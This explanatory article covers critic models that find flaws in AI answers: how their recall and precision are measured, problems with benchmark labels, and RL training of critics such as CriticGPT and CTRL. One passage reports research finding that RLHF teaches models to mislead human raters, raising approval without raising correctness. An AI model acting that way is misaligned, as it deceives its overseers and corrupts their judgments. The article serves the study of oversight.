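# Critic models that reason: reinforcement learning and inference compute for finding flaws

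## What a critic model does and what extra reasoning adds

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique, a text that points out what is wrong with the answer. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator, and it can also serve as the critic. A critique contains one or more complaints and often ends in a verdict or a score. Researchers in mathematics care mostly about the verdict and usually call a model that delivers one a verifier. Judging an answer and finding its flaws are different tasks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper on training language models with an AI judge, uses one question about whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and another about which step is the earliest to contain an error.

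Developers use critics to help people judge answers, and also to supply the signal that trains a generator.

### One answer, one critique, one decision

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. One task asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses anything outside the directory `/safedir`. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows ChatGPT's answer to this task with a critique by CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4.

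OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) prints the answer's code. The code converts the requested path to an absolute one, uses Python's `startswith` to check whether the resulting text begins with `/safedir`, and raises an error if it does not. This looks right, and it blocks the attacks a reviewer would probably try first. The critique highlights the `startswith` line and notes that a directory with a similar name would pass the check, as would a symlink, which is a file system entry that points to a file somewhere else.

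| Requested path | Correct behaviour | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | allow | allows |
| `/etc/passwd` | refuse | refuses |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | refuse | refuses |
| `/safedir-old/keys.txt` | refuse | allows |
| `/safedir/link`, a symlink to `/etc/passwd` | refuse | allows |

The human reviewer now has two specific claims to test about a function that had seemed fine. The reviewer can create a directory called `/safedir-old` and request a file from it in a minute. Both claims are correct. Experienced programmers make the same mistake. CodeQL's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* page describes it for Java, and a May 2026 advisory in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing reports that it had returned to the Python package `pymdownx.snippets` after an earlier fix.

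The critique's suggested repair would leave the symlink flaw in place. It recommends `commonpath`, which compares whole directory names and so stops `/safedir-old` from passing as `/safedir`. But the original code calls `abspath`, which only normalizes the text of the path. According to the documentation of Python's *os.path* module, `realpath` is the function that resolves symlinks. A careful reviewer would mark the answer as unsafe, accept both complaints and amend the fix.

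A critic could also make bad complaints about the same function. "The function has no docstring" would be a nitpick because it is true but not worth the reader's time. "The function fails on relative paths" would be a hallucinated flaw because `abspath` handles them by joining them to the current directory.

### Why raters need help

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it produce outputs, giving each output a numerical reward, and shifting the model towards outputs that earned more. For most questions nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, and the generator, the model that writes the answers, learns to produce ones that the reward model scores highly. The reward model also learns to imitate the raters' mistakes,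 and the generator learns to exploit them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave computer science and engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a model-written program was correct, and let them run the program and write their own tests. The students misjudged 31% of programs from the model before RLHF and 46% afterwards. Their approval rate rose by 14 percentage points, while the programs hardly became more correct. The researchers deliberately rewarded programs for passing just the two simplest tests for their task, because the students themselves wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. A developer with thorough tests would get a better result, but the error rate also rose from 41% to 48% on a reading-comprehension task, where the reward model was trained on a widely used collection of human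 preferences.

Critics are appealing because checking a stated flaw is often easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are quick to verify but may be slow to find. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested with 32 university graduates whether judging a critique is also easier than writing one. On school mathematics questions, participants who answered from scratch scored 66%. Those who first read and criticised two such answers scored 83%, and those who also read two critiques scored 91%, in about the same time per question.

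Part of that gain comes from accumulated work, since each later participant saw everything the earlier ones had written. A majority vote over five independent answers is a fairer baseline because it takes about the same total effort. It scored 82% on the mathematics questions, which reduces the advantage of judging critiques to nine points. On questions from China's civil service examination, the advantage shrinks to about two points. Checking is therefore easier than finding, but how much easier varies a lot with the task.

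People also check imperfectly. *EduPanel* (2026), a paper on an AI judge of teaching videos, planted errors in the judge's output and asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. A reader may well miss a false claim that a critique states confidently.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three numbers measure how well a critic separates flawed answers from sound ones. Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers, 20 of them flawed, and rejects 15 of the flawed answers and 8 of the sound ones.

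| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

- **Recall** is the share of flawed answers that the critic rejects: 15/20, or 75%.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of sound answers that it rejects: 8/80, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of its rejections that are justified: 15/23, or about 65%.

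Accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. The critic in the table judges 87 of 100 answers correctly, but a critic that accepts every answer would judge 80 correctly and catch no flaws.

Precision also depends on how often the generator errs, so a critic can become less useful as the generator improves, even if the critic itself doesn't change. If a better generator produces 1,000 answers with only 40 flawed, and the critic's recall stays at 75% and its false-alarm rate at 10%, the critic rejects 30 flawed answers and 96 sound ones. Its precision drops to 24%.

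Recall and precision also apply to individual complaints. Here, recall is the share of real flaws that the critique mentions, and precision is the share of its complaints that are justified, though people disagree about which ones are.

Adding complaints to a critique can raise recall but never lower it, because the flaws already named stay on the list. Precision falls whenever the next complaint is less likely to be right than the average of those already there. This is usually the case, because a critic tends to keep adding complaints after it has named the obvious flaws. If the file-access function has two real flaws and the critic names both, any three further complaints must be false or trivial, and precision falls from 100% to 40%. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that longer critiques were more likely to contain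 nitpicks and hallucinated flaws.

Whole-answer verdicts behave the same way. If the critic in the table becomes stricter and rejects ten more answers, three flawed and seven sound, its recall rises to 90%, its false-alarm rate rises to 19% and its precision falls to 55%. This changes the critic's operating point, which is its balance of recall and precision, but not its ability to tell good answers from bad. A prompt alone can set that balance. The critic prompt in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) states that coverage matters more than precision and asks for up to five candidate locations when the critic is unsure where a solution first goes wrong. But the same prompt ends by asking the critic to report only errors it is certain of.

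Limiting a critic to a short list of points does not by itself prevent incorrect ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. They limited each AI reviewer to five points per paper, and the AI reviews averaged 4.2 points, compared with 8.8 for the human reviews. The AI reviewers still raised more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct points were more often significant.

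False complaints can damage good answers as well as waste time. *ReCrit* (2026) reports a test in which the language model Qwen3-max answered biology questions, received feedback from a critic and could then revise its answers. The model changed 7% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones, and its overall accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%.

### From imitation to reasoning

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained the first critics in the line of work that led to CriticGPT. Their generator wrote summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and the critic learned by imitating human-written critiques. In the main experiment, people searched summaries for flaws, some unaided and some with eight model-written critiques. The aided group found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the aided group also found more major and critical ones.

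This result did not show whether the aided readers were just accepting whatever the model suggested. So the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Unaided readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time and aided readers 45%. The summary writers also judged the readers' complaints, and considered 71% of those from aided readers valid, compared with 73% of those from unaided readers. Assistance raised recall with almost no loss of precision, at least partly because readers could reject the model's bad suggestions. The task was easy, though, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary.

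Saunders and colleagues argue that a model can criticise its own work because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) raises the objection that a model aware of a flaw should not have produced the flawed answer. The data from Saunders and colleagues partly support their argument. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the models were better at predicting that a summary had a flaw than at naming it, and this gap did not clearly close as models grew. The gap matters because a correct verdict without a stated reason gives a human reviewer nothing to check.

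CriticGPT followed in 2024 and replaced pure imitation with RLHF. The next change came from reasoning models, language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This is ordinary text in which the model works through intermediate steps and sometimes abandons an approach. *ExComm* (2026) recounts that o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, needed only a simple prompt to agree closely with human annotators on where mathematical solutions first go wrong. Reasoning models also catch mistakes in their own chains of thought. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies how they detect errors inserted into these chains and still correct the final answer.

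A critic can use its chain of thought to test a suspicion before reporting it. If it suspects the `startswith` line, it can make up the path `/safedir-old/keys.txt`, trace it through the code and see that it passes the check. It can also work out what `abspath` does and drop a mistaken complaint about relative paths. In principle, reasoning can therefore improve both recall and precision, whereas simply listing more problems raises recall at the expense of precision.

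One way to get this benefit is to train the critic's reasoning by rewarding accurate critiques. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a single model to alternate between solving a problem and criticising its own steps. After training by imitation alone, the model marked only 4% of its answers as incorrect when 27% were. After reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate critiques, it marked 21% as incorrect when 29% were. Its F1 score, which here is high only if the model recognises both correct and incorrect answers, rose from 34% to 56%. Some of that gain comes from objecting more often, which can by itself improve the score of a critic that approves nearly everything.

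Developers can also give a critic more inference compute, the computation used to run a model, without changing its training. Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes computation, so a longer chain of thought uses more inference compute. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of inference compute for an OpenAI code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Even with a small amount, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, and extra thinking mostly reduced false alarms. The test could not count new bugs the reviewer found, so it may understate how much longer thinking improves recall.

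Inference compute can instead go into many separate critiques of the same answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second critique may mention a flaw that the first one missed, or invent one. Saunders and colleagues produced the eight critiques they showed readers by sampling at different levels of randomness, removing duplicates, and sorting the rest by the model's own estimate of how helpful each critique was. Showing only the highest-ranked critiques instead of all eight favours precision over recall, provided that the ranking places real flaws above plausible inventions.

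## How real flaws and false complaints are counted

Every recall or precision figure depends on which complaints are judged real. In some tests, people read each critique and judge its complaints. In others, a language model compares the critique with flaws that people recorded beforehand. Both methods produce errors, and some of those errors lower the best critics' scores.

### What raters scored in the CriticGPT study

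McAleese and colleagues use two critiques of the same buggy program to illustrate the problem. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other contains no errors but raises only two quibbles. A single score would hide this difference, so the researchers had contractors rate several attributes of each critique from 1 to 7.

| Attribute | Question for the rater | 1 means | 7 means |
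|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion | Does the critique point out a particular bug, described in advance? | definitely missed | definitely included |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | missing problems | all problems mentioned |
| Nitpicks | Does it have at least one? | no | yes |
| Hallucinated bugs | Does it have at least one "fake problem"? | no | yes |
| Overall helpfulness | How good is it relative to the others? | the worst | the best |

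The first two attributes resemble recall. The questions about nitpicks and hallucinated bugs only roughly measure precision. A score of 4 on them means "I'm unsure", so the scale measures how confident the rater is that the critique contains at least one bad complaint. A critique with one invented bug can therefore score the same as one with five.

The line between a nitpick and a fake problem is also hard to draw. CriticGPT's full critique of the `/safedir` function includes a correct comment about `startswith`, but it also says that the function opens files only for reading and so ignores users who need to write. The task never mentioned writing, so one rater could reasonably call this a nitpick and another a fake problem.

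Contractors saw four critiques of the same answer at once, because people rate more consistently within a comparison than across separate ones. They did not know the source of any critique. The researchers then calculated how often one critic outscored another and summarised the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. If two critics have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, but it does not measure how many bugs either critic found.

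### Why a known bug helps raters agree

Reference bugs, the ones described in advance, came from two sources. For one test set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and explained each one as if they had caught it in code review. They had access to a critic and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The other set used answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average.

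Raters agreed more about whether a critique included the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary low-rated answers without a reference bug. They agreed more about which was better when the code came with an inserted bug and a description of it.

Without a reference bug, a rater has to check claims that may be obscure and notice important problems that none of the critiques mention. A description of a reference bug makes part of this much easier, because the rater only has to decide whether a critique describes the same bug. Some of the improvement may have come from the severity of the bugs, though, since raters have a clearer reason to prefer a critique that catches a severe bug.

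### Two labelling conventions

Whole-answer verdicts are simpler to grade than critiques, but papers differ on which answers they count as positive. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats a correct proof as the positive case, so its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. One of its test sets comes from *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of model-written solutions to competition problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same benchmark, but its positive case is a proof with at least one incorrect step.

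| Term in the paper | If a correct answer is positive | If a flaw is positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | missed flaw | false alarm |
| False negative | false alarm | missed flaw |
| TPR | 100% minus the false-alarm rate | recall |
| TNR | recall | 100% minus the false-alarm rate |
| Precision | share of acceptances that are justified | share of rejections that are justified |

The meaning of "false positive" can even change within a paper. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its error analysis to mean a flawed proof that a verifier accepted, and in its instructions for grading critiques to mean an unfounded complaint.

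Many papers on proofs combine the two rates into a balanced F1 score, the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR:

Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a critic needs both to be high to score well. A critic that accepts every answer has a TPR of 100%, a TNR of 0% and a balanced F1 of 0%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is still 50%.

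*Hard2Verify* warns that ProcessBench, an older benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, calls this score "F1". Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it can give very different results. The critic in the earlier example rejected 15 of 20 flawed answers and 8 of 80 sound ones. Its balanced F1 is 82% whichever class counts as positive. Its ordinary F1 is 70% if flawed answers are the positive class and 92% if sound answers are.

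Balanced F1 also ignores how common flaws are. With the better generator described earlier, the critic's balanced F1 would still be 82%, even though its precision was only 24%. A developer who wants to know how much of a reviewer's time a critic will waste also needs its precision.

Similar balanced F1 scores can hide very different operating points. Kong and colleagues tested models on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, each with an expert's assessment. Their results for four models look like this in terms of recall and false alarms:

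| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73% | 21% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 6% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 4% | 54% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview score within two points of each other on balanced F1. But GPT-5.2 rejected a third of the valid proofs, while Gemini rejected very few valid ones but missed half of the flawed ones.

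### Rejected proofs that were really wrong

All of these rates assume that the labels are right. Huang and colleagues checked this for IMO-GradingBench, a collection of human-graded solutions to problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. Their method checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. They read the reasons for each rejection of a proof that human graders had given full marks.

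A reason counted as critical if it identified an error that undermined the whole proof or a gap that would be difficult to fill. Minor reasons pointed out typos and slips that are easy to fix. The remaining reasons were "nonsense", meaning the model had misunderstood the problem or made an unfounded claim.

| Model used as critic | Rejections reviewed | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
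| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In one case, the task was to find every function that satisfies a certain equation. The proof assumed that if 2 is the smallest positive number where the function equals zero, then the function is zero at exactly the even numbers. It made a similar assumption about multiples of 3. The functions it found do satisfy the equation, but the proof never ruled out others. Human graders had given it 7 out of 7. GPT-5 pointed out the gap, and the benchmark counted this as a false alarm.

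Another rejection shows why the minor category is needed. GPT-5 found a sign error in a geometry proof and claimed that it undermined a later equation. The researchers agreed that the sign was wrong, but found that the error cancelled out without affecting the result. They suggest that the proof deserved 5 or 6 points instead of the full 7 it received in IMO-GradingBench. Huang and colleagues count any proof below full marks as incorrect, so correcting the grade would make GPT-5's rejection count as justified, even though its claim about the later equation was wrong. Yet they also instruct the critic to accept proofs whose only problems are minor.

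The effect on the scores could be large. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs counted as correct in the full benchmark. If the 20 reviewed cases are typical, half of those rejections were justified, and its real false-alarm rate was about 8%. It would then have rejected only about 3% of the sound proofs for nonsensical reasons.

These corrections warrant caution because the researchers reviewed the cases themselves and had an interest in finding that their method was right, although they published the cases for others to check. The samples are also small. Nine critical errors out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 23% to 68%. Huang and colleagues write that most of these rejections by GPT-5-mini and stronger models identified critical errors, which is true of the three models together (27 of 50) but not of GPT-5 alone. The review also covered only rejections. If the graders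 and the critic both missed an error, the proof still counts as a correct acceptance, so the review could raise the critic's score but never lower it.

Even so, a critic that gets better at finding errors the graders missed will appear to raise more false alarms, and its balanced F1 may fall. Small differences between strong critics on such a benchmark may therefore reflect how closely they agree with its graders. The labels are much less of a problem for weak critics. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rejections of supposedly correct proofs were almost all nonsense, so counting them as false alarms was mostly right.

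Huang and colleagues responded by also testing whether their checks helped Gemini 3 models solve difficult problems, where a better critic should lead to better final answers. GPT-5 labeled another of their benchmarks, which they use only for weaker models. A stronger critic would have the same problem there, because any error it found that GPT-5 had missed would count as a false alarm.

Kong and colleagues reached a different conclusion about GPT-5.5, which rejected 95 proofs that their experts considered valid. They attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating conventional omissions or harmless notation as serious errors. Their labels may be more reliable, because experts with doctoral-level training examined each proof in full. But the analysis assumed the labels were correct. It sorted the rejections into excessive strictness, differences of interpretation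 and "other", and was not designed to find errors the experts had missed.

### Complaints beyond the expert's notes

A critic can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, so Kong and colleagues compare the critic's complaints with the expert's notes. The expert classifies an error as fatal if it invalidates the whole argument and recoverable if it is local and easy to fix. The expert records the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, but does not have to list anything after it, because the proof has already failed.

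A critic may raise a valid objection to a step after the first fatal error, where the expert had no reason to annotate. The benchmark does not count a complaint about such a step as false merely because it is missing from the expert's notes. The complaint can still count as false if nothing in the proof supports it.

A complaint about an unmarked step before the fatal error counts as false, even if the critic is right and the expert overlooked something. The judge, the language model gpt-oss-120b, is instructed to treat the notes as the truth and not to regrade the proof.

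One example in the benchmark is a flawed proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 9 assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal error. Step 5 contains a recoverable mistake about a sign convention. A critic that finds both errors and makes no significant false complaints scores 1 point, and one that finds only the error in step 9 scores 0.75. A critic that rejects the proof solely because of step 5 scores 0.5, and one that accepts the proof scores 0.

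With this scoring, GPT-5.5's result on flawed proofs fell from 73% to 55%, and the average drop across all models tested was 12 points. The scoring is still fairly generous, because a critic gets half a point for rejecting a flawed proof even if it misses the fatal error.

### Can a model grade the critiques?

Kong and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human experts 97% of the time, which they attribute to how easy it is to compare a critique with expert notes. The evidence from code review is less reassuring. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 code reviews from GitHub, in *From Static to Dynamic*. They asked four senior developers to judge whether a sample of model-written review comments had identified known defects, then compared these judgments with several automatic measures.

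Agreement was measured with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, which measure overlapping wording, scored 0.27 and 0.21. This is unsurprising, because two reviewers can describe the same bug in different words. Language models that gave comments a general quality score did better, at 0.55 to 0.60. Asking a model whether a comment identified a specific known defect worked best, scoring between 0.67 and 0.73 depending on the model.

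The researchers used the best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, for the rest of their experiments. A kappa of 0.73 is substantial agreement, but there is still enough disagreement to make small differences between critics unreliable. It also can't be compared directly with the 97% that Kong and colleagues report, because kappa, unlike a simple percentage, corrects for agreement by chance.

Both results concern the easier part of grading, where the judge already has a list of real flaws. They don't show how well a model can decide whether a complaint outside that list is true.

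### Why a new bug earns no credit

Suppose the answer key for the `/safedir` function lists only the problem with similarly named directories. One critic reports that problem. Another reports it and also points out that a symlink can lead outside the directory. Both critics have a measured recall of 100%. The second critique is better, but its measured precision is only 50% because the symlink problem isn't in the key.

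MCR-Bench's answer key contains only defects that human reviewers raised when the code was first written, so a model can easily be marked wrong for finding a real defect that they missed. Zheng and colleagues excluded code changes that later turned out to have introduced bugs, which removes some of the missed defects but not those that nobody noticed. GPT-5.2's measured precision of 62% may therefore be too low. Many of the unmatched complaints were wrong, though. When programmers examined the models' false complaints, they attributed about a third to defects that developers had already fixed and 28% to optional suggestions or speculation presented as defects.

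The answer key also determines which complaints count. About 22% of the defects in MCR-Bench are in the "trivial" category, which covers cosmetic problems such as misspellings. A critic can earn credit there for reporting a misspelling, but a rater in the CriticGPT study might have marked the same complaint as a nitpick.

Relying on known bugs can affect training too. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on code with inserted bugs, and found that the version trained with reinforcement learning alone left out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Raters could recognise new flaws when answering the questions about comprehensiveness and hallucinated bugs, but they agreed less on these questions.

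The same study also looked for flaws without an answer key. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The two figures do not directly measure the critic's benefit, because the first covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and its critique may have influenced the reviewers.

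## Training a critic by reinforcement learning on verdicts and repairs

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every critique written during training, which can mean over a million scores. For CriticGPT, these scores came from a reward model that imitated human ratings. Most later work uses answers that a computer can check, such as programs with tests or solutions to mathematics problems with known results, and derives the reward from that check instead of scoring the text of the critique.

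Two kinds of reward are common when training a critic by reinforcement learning. With a verdict reward, the critic is rewarded when its verdict on an answer matches the known label. With a repair reward, the generator uses the critique to revise its answer, and the critic is rewarded if the revised answer passes the check.

Neither reward depends directly on whether the complaints are true. A critic earns the verdict reward on the `/safedir` function by rejecting the code, whatever reason it gives. It earns the repair reward if the revised function passes the tests. If those tests include a similarly named directory but no symlink, a revision that uses `commonpath` will pass, and the critique will earn the full repair reward even though the symlink flaw remains.

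Labels for this kind of training are easy to get. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a critic to judge the work of coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. The critic answers yes or no, and its reward is +1 if the answer agrees with the unit tests and −1 if it does not. About 9% of the training data includes written examples of reasoning, and the rest has only test results.

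### How CTRL learns from repaired programs

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the repair reward to train a critic called CTRL. The critic and the generator both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic is trained. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". The critic is prompted not to write the solution itself.

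Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, and the untrained model rarely wrote a critique that led to a successful repair. The researchers therefore first produced good examples by running each program on its tests and giving the model a hint based on the outcome.

| Test outcome | Hint given to the model |
|---|---|
| Passes every test | The draft is correct, so keep the feedback short and positive |
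| Fails every test | The draft is entirely wrong, so recommend a fresh start |
| Passes some tests | The input, expected output and actual output of a failed test |
| Crashes | The code and the error message |

The model saw this hint while writing a critique but was not allowed to mention it, and the researchers discarded critiques that did. They then removed the hints and used the remaining critiques for supervised finetuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. The critic had to write the same kind of critique from the problem and the program alone.

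Finetuning raised the F1 score of the critic's verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs, from 61% to 69%. But the revised programs were no better than those revised using the untrained model's critiques. The finetuned critic helped the generator fix more wrong programs but also led it to break more correct ones.

The second stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same input. For each program, the critic writes eight critiques. The generator writes one revision for each critique, and the reward R is 1 if that revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. The advantage of critique *i*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

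A_i = (R(y_i) − μ_G) / σ_G

where y_i is the revised program, and μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.

If two of the eight revisions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successful critiques each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. Training therefore concentrates on programs where the wording of the critique can affect whether a revision passes. A penalty also keeps the critic from drifting too far from a reference model.

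Xie and colleagues first tried Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward, but the predictions were unstable. They suggest that a critique's value depends on all of its parts together, which makes it hard to credit any one passage. GRPO avoids the problem by drawing more samples. The stated settings are 18,820 problems, four programs per problem, eight critiques per program and two passes through the data, for a total of about 1.2 million critiques.

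The main benchmark was CodeContests, a set of difficult competitive programming problems. Pass@1 is the share of problems whose final program passes every test.

| Feedback before revision | Pass@1 | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained model's critique of its own program | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after finetuning only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
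| One CTRL critique | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Three rounds with CTRL | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |
| Untrained model's critique, written with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

The paper defines the last column as a share of the initially correct programs, but the figures add up only as shares of all problems (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). Since only 7.88% of the programs were initially correct, the finetuned critic led the generator to break about 38% of them. The critic trained further with reinforcement learning led it to break about 11%.

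One CTRL critique, written without running any code, worked as well as one from an untrained critic that had the test results. Reinforcement learning barely improved the critic's verdicts, raising the average F1 score from 68.6% to 69.1%. Most of the improvement in its critiques therefore probably came from better advice, or from a shift in the kinds of mistake the critic made, rather than from a greater ability to tell good programs from bad.

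The critic also helped a generator it had never trained with. Five rounds of its critiques raised the Pass@1 of OpenAI's GPT-4o on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems, a CTRL critique helped GPT-4o less than one from the untrained Qwen model. One CTRL critique raised its score from 32.3% to 33.4%, while one Qwen critique raised it to 35.4%. Revisions guided by CTRL also tended to run more slowly. When Qwen was the generator, 16.6% of its revised LiveCodeBench programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of its original programs.

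### What repeated repair does to correct answers

A simple model explains why spoiled answers matter so much. At any moment an answer is either correct or wrong. In each round of critique and revision, a correct answer stays correct with probability p_cc, and a wrong answer becomes correct with probability p_cw. If a share p of answers is correct before the round, the share afterwards is

p′ = p × p_cc + (1 − p) × p_cw

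Xie and colleagues use this model to simulate critics of different strengths. Their strong critic keeps 90% of correct answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones. The generator starts with 10% of its answers correct. After one round, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% are correct. The next two rounds raise this to 51.6% and 61%.

Progress slows because there are fewer wrong answers left to fix and more correct ones to spoil. It stops when the two flows are equal, at

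p* = p_cw / (p_cw + 1 − p_cc) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%

More rounds with this critic would not raise accuracy past 75%. The weak critic in the same simulation keeps 70% of correct answers and fixes 15% of wrong ones, so accuracy levels off at 33%.

The model accounts for false complaints through p_cc. A correct answer usually goes wrong because the critic rejects it and the generator then breaks it while trying to fix a problem that does not exist. Suppose the critic has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and that revising a rejected answer reverses its correctness half the time, whether it was right or wrong. Then 30% of wrong answers are fixed and 10% of correct ones are spoiled, which matches the strong critic's figures.

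If a stricter critic raises recall to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 50%, it fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 25% of correct ones.

| Correct answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original critic | 10% | 36% | 52% | 61% | 75% |
| Stricter critic | 10% | 44% | 55% | 59% | 62% |

The stricter critic is better in the first two rounds, when most answers are wrong and a rejection is usually justified. From the third round on, its false alarms outweigh the benefit of its higher recall. How strict the critic should be therefore depends on how good the answers already are.

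The same effect appears on MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 77.8% of the problems without help. After five rounds with GPT-4o as the critic, it had fixed 4.3% of them but spoiled 7.6%, and its score had dropped to 74.6%. With CTRL it fixed fewer (3.2%) but spoiled far fewer (2.4%), and its score rose to 78.7%.

The model overestimates Pass@1 in later rounds. In CTRL's first round on CodeContests, the generator kept about 89% of correct programs correct, close to the strong critic's 90%, but it fixed only about 5% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed constant, Pass@1 would reach 17.8% after three rounds and 22% after five. The measured figures were 15.2% and 16.2%, probably because the easiest repairs happen first and the remaining wrong programs are harder to fix.

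### DeepCritic and the first wrong step

A critic can easily guess a single correct-or-incorrect verdict. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding verdict reward for mathematics. Its critic checks a solution step by step and must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The critic earns 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, even if it correctly rejects a solution but misidentifies the first wrong step.

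The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model whose critiques mostly repeated the solution's argument and then agreed with it. To train it out of this, they had a model ten times larger write about 4,500 long critiques of solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step as right or wrong.

The larger model critiqued each step separately, then wrote a second critique that either tested the step in a different way or looked for mistakes in the first. The researchers kept a solution only if the second round of verdicts matched the human labels at every step. They then had the model merge the two critiques of each step into one. In about 1,300 of the 27,800 steps they kept, the first critique was wrong and the second corrected it, which gives the small model examples of how to correct its own mistakes.

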